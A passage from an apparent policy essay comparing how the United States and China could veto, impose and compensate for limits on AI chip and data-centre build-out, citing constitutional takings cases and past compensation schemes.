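The US government has also moved closer to China's methods. Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's National Economic Council, called the Intel stake a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund. The government can threaten companies with the loss of contracts or export licenses, and the Intel documents suggest that such pressure works. The amount of public money is therefore a poor way to distinguish the two systems, which differ more in what happens when a company or region refuses to cooperate.

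### Who could veto a limit

In China, nobody outside the top leadership could formally stop a limit that Xi wanted. Companies and provinces could only argue against it beforehand or evade it afterward.

In the United States, the president can refuse an agreement on limits, and Trump has shown little interest in restraint. A treaty also needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, even though the United States had led the negotiations. A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority, as Richard Nixon did with the SALT I freeze in 1972. Companies could still lobby both houses and then challenge the resulting law in court. An EU agreement could take even longer if it needed approval from all 27 member states.

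The US government can act quickly where it controls funding or exports. The new rule on renting American chips to Chinese companies took effect without a vote in Congress. Power Magazine reports that the Energy Department has canceled or revised more than $83 billion of the $104 billion in loans and commitments it inherited from the Biden administration. But a president can't stop Amazon's expansion by withdrawing federal money, because Amazon uses barely any. Beijing could at least slow the part of China's build-out that public bodies pay for.

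Many American institutions can veto a limit, which makes it harder to adopt. Once a limit is in place, though, courts, journalists and employees who talk to Congress would make it harder for the government to help companies cheat in secret. Chinese negotiators would still have to worry that a new president could withdraw after the next election.

### Compensation

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without fair compensation, so if officials seized a company's chips, the government would have to pay for them. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a program that made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop.

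Owners would have a weaker claim if the government left the chips in place and restricted their use. Courts then usually weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the kind of action the government took. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free up workers and equipment for more important mining. The Supreme Court decided in 1958 that the government owed the mine owners nothing. In 2002 the Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. A training threshold would probably weaken chip owners' claim further, because they could still use their chips for other work.

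After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany brought forward the closure of its nuclear plants, months after it had extended their lives. The constitutional court found that the utilities that owned them deserved some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion. Owners of AI data centers could make a similar argument if a government encouraged them to build and then reversed its policy.

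Chinese law also offers compensation when an agency withdraws a valid license in the public interest. But the courts answer to the Party, and cryptocurrency miners received nothing. Beijing could set Alibaba's compensation, and Alibaba would have little choice but to accept it. Payments to state-owned data centers would mostly move money between public bodies, which would matter a great deal to indebted cities but leave the state as a whole no poorer.

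Compensation would cost much more in the United States. The earlier illustrations assumed that a freeze would strand about 15% of recent spending in unfinished buildings. At that rate, the five companies would lose as much as $124 billion of their planned 2026 spending, three and a half times the loss for all of China if a freeze began at the end of 2027. American law might not require the government to cover any of that loss.

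Congress might choose to pay anyway to win votes for a limit. When it ended tobacco quotas in 2004, it promised growers and quota owners about $10 billion and made tobacco companies cover the cost. Farmers attract more sympathy than Amazon, so a similar deal for data centers would probably have to focus on people who lost indirectly, such as utility customers and counties that depended on the tax. Beijing could compensate its companies and cities more easily because it wouldn't need voters to approve the spending.
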